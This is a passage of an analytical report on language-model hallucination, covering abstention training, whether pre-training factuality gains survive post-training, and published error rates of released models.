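The new problems led the three larger models to refuse often but hardly helped the smallest. Shi, Zhao and Song describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, though it reached 10 points on AMC23, or four of that test's 40 problems. On most of the other mathematics tests, the loss was five points or less.

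These results apply less directly to factual errors than they appear to, because an unanswerable question differs from one that has an answer the model doesn't know. Abstaining on solvable problems still earned no reward, so the training didn't encourage a model to admit that it couldn't find a solution. None of the eight tests contains answerable factual questions, so they can't show whether a model that refused 99% of SelfAware would also refuse many questions about birthdays that it could answer. A manual check of the training data also found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes had not produced a valid unanswerable problem.

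The ordinary training took only about 150 GPU-hours for the larger models, a tiny amount compared with pre-training, and left refusal rates near zero even though every prompt included an invitation to say "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* provides similar evidence. A developer who teaches a base model to abstain with an [IDK] token during pre-training would have to keep rewarding its use in later stages, or similar training could stop the model from using it.

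### Which pre-training gains have survived?

*PretrainRL* applies the same remedy before and after post-training. With it, the base version of Qwen3-4B scored 37.69% on PopQA and the instruction-tuned version scored 33.21%, but about half of this gap was there before the remedy.

The paper's other measure gives even less support to the view that post-training makes knowledge rigid. The share of questions with the right answer among the model's 50 most probable candidates rose by 34.8 points in the base version and 36.5 points in the instruction-tuned version (from 24.09% to 60.62%).

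This experiment varies when the remedy is applied, but it doesn't test whether the gain lasts. For that, the team would have had to post-train the improved base model and test it again. Most work on other remedies has the same gap:

| Change in pre-training | Later training | What is known about the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Related documents in one sequence | Fine-tuning on tasks with long texts | An average lead of 1.6 points remained |
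| [IDK] token | None tested | Unknown |
| Factuality reward from a judge model | None tested | Unknown |
| Diffusion instead of left-to-right prediction | Full post-training | Mixed results, without matched training |
| Differential attention, in Motif 3 | Full post-training | No version with ordinary attention for comparison |
| Engram memory, in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Full post-training | No version without the memory for comparison |

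The experiment that placed related documents together comes closest to a proper test, but it measured the use of long texts, not false statements. Motif 3 and V4.1-Flash show only that developers can post-train such networks successfully.

Gains in knowledge may last better than gains in abstention. The all-or-nothing reward left Qwen3-8B's forced-answer accuracy on PopQA almost unchanged, so it neither added nor erased facts. The same reward greatly changed how often the model abstained, and Shi, Zhao and Song's training also greatly changed abstention, but in the opposite direction. These experiments began with ordinary models, however, and knowledge from a special pre-training method might be easier to lose.

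### Error rates of released models

The best current models still make many errors on difficult questions. The top score on AA-Omniscience v1.1, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, is 67. The model with that score therefore answered at least 67% of questions correctly and at most 16.5% wrongly. The score doesn't determine how the remaining questions divide between partly correct answers and abstentions.

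Motif 3 is weaker but better documented. If its non-hallucination score is 100 minus the benchmark's hallucination rate, it answered about 30% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 20% wrongly, and abstained or was partly right on the other 50%. A likely cause is the reward for abstaining in post-training, which its developer disclosed. Under that reward, answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above one in three, which is equivalent to a penalty of half a point per error.

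OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, each list a single hallucination test, on cases that users flagged. Such a test can track progress on known problems, but flagged cases are unlikely to be typical, so the error rate on them doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises "a significant step up on factuality".

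An older OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives rates for real ChatGPT requests with web search switched on. It compares two GPT-5 models from 2025 with their predecessors:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
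| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

Both newer models made fewer errors but gave slightly fewer correct claims per answer. Because the models could search the web, these rates are weak evidence of how well they recall facts from memory.

None of these figures can be credited to pre-training, because successive products can differ in their training text, network, post-training and use of search at once. DeepSeek publishes SimpleQA Verified scores for its base models, so outsiders can at least compare recall before post-training.
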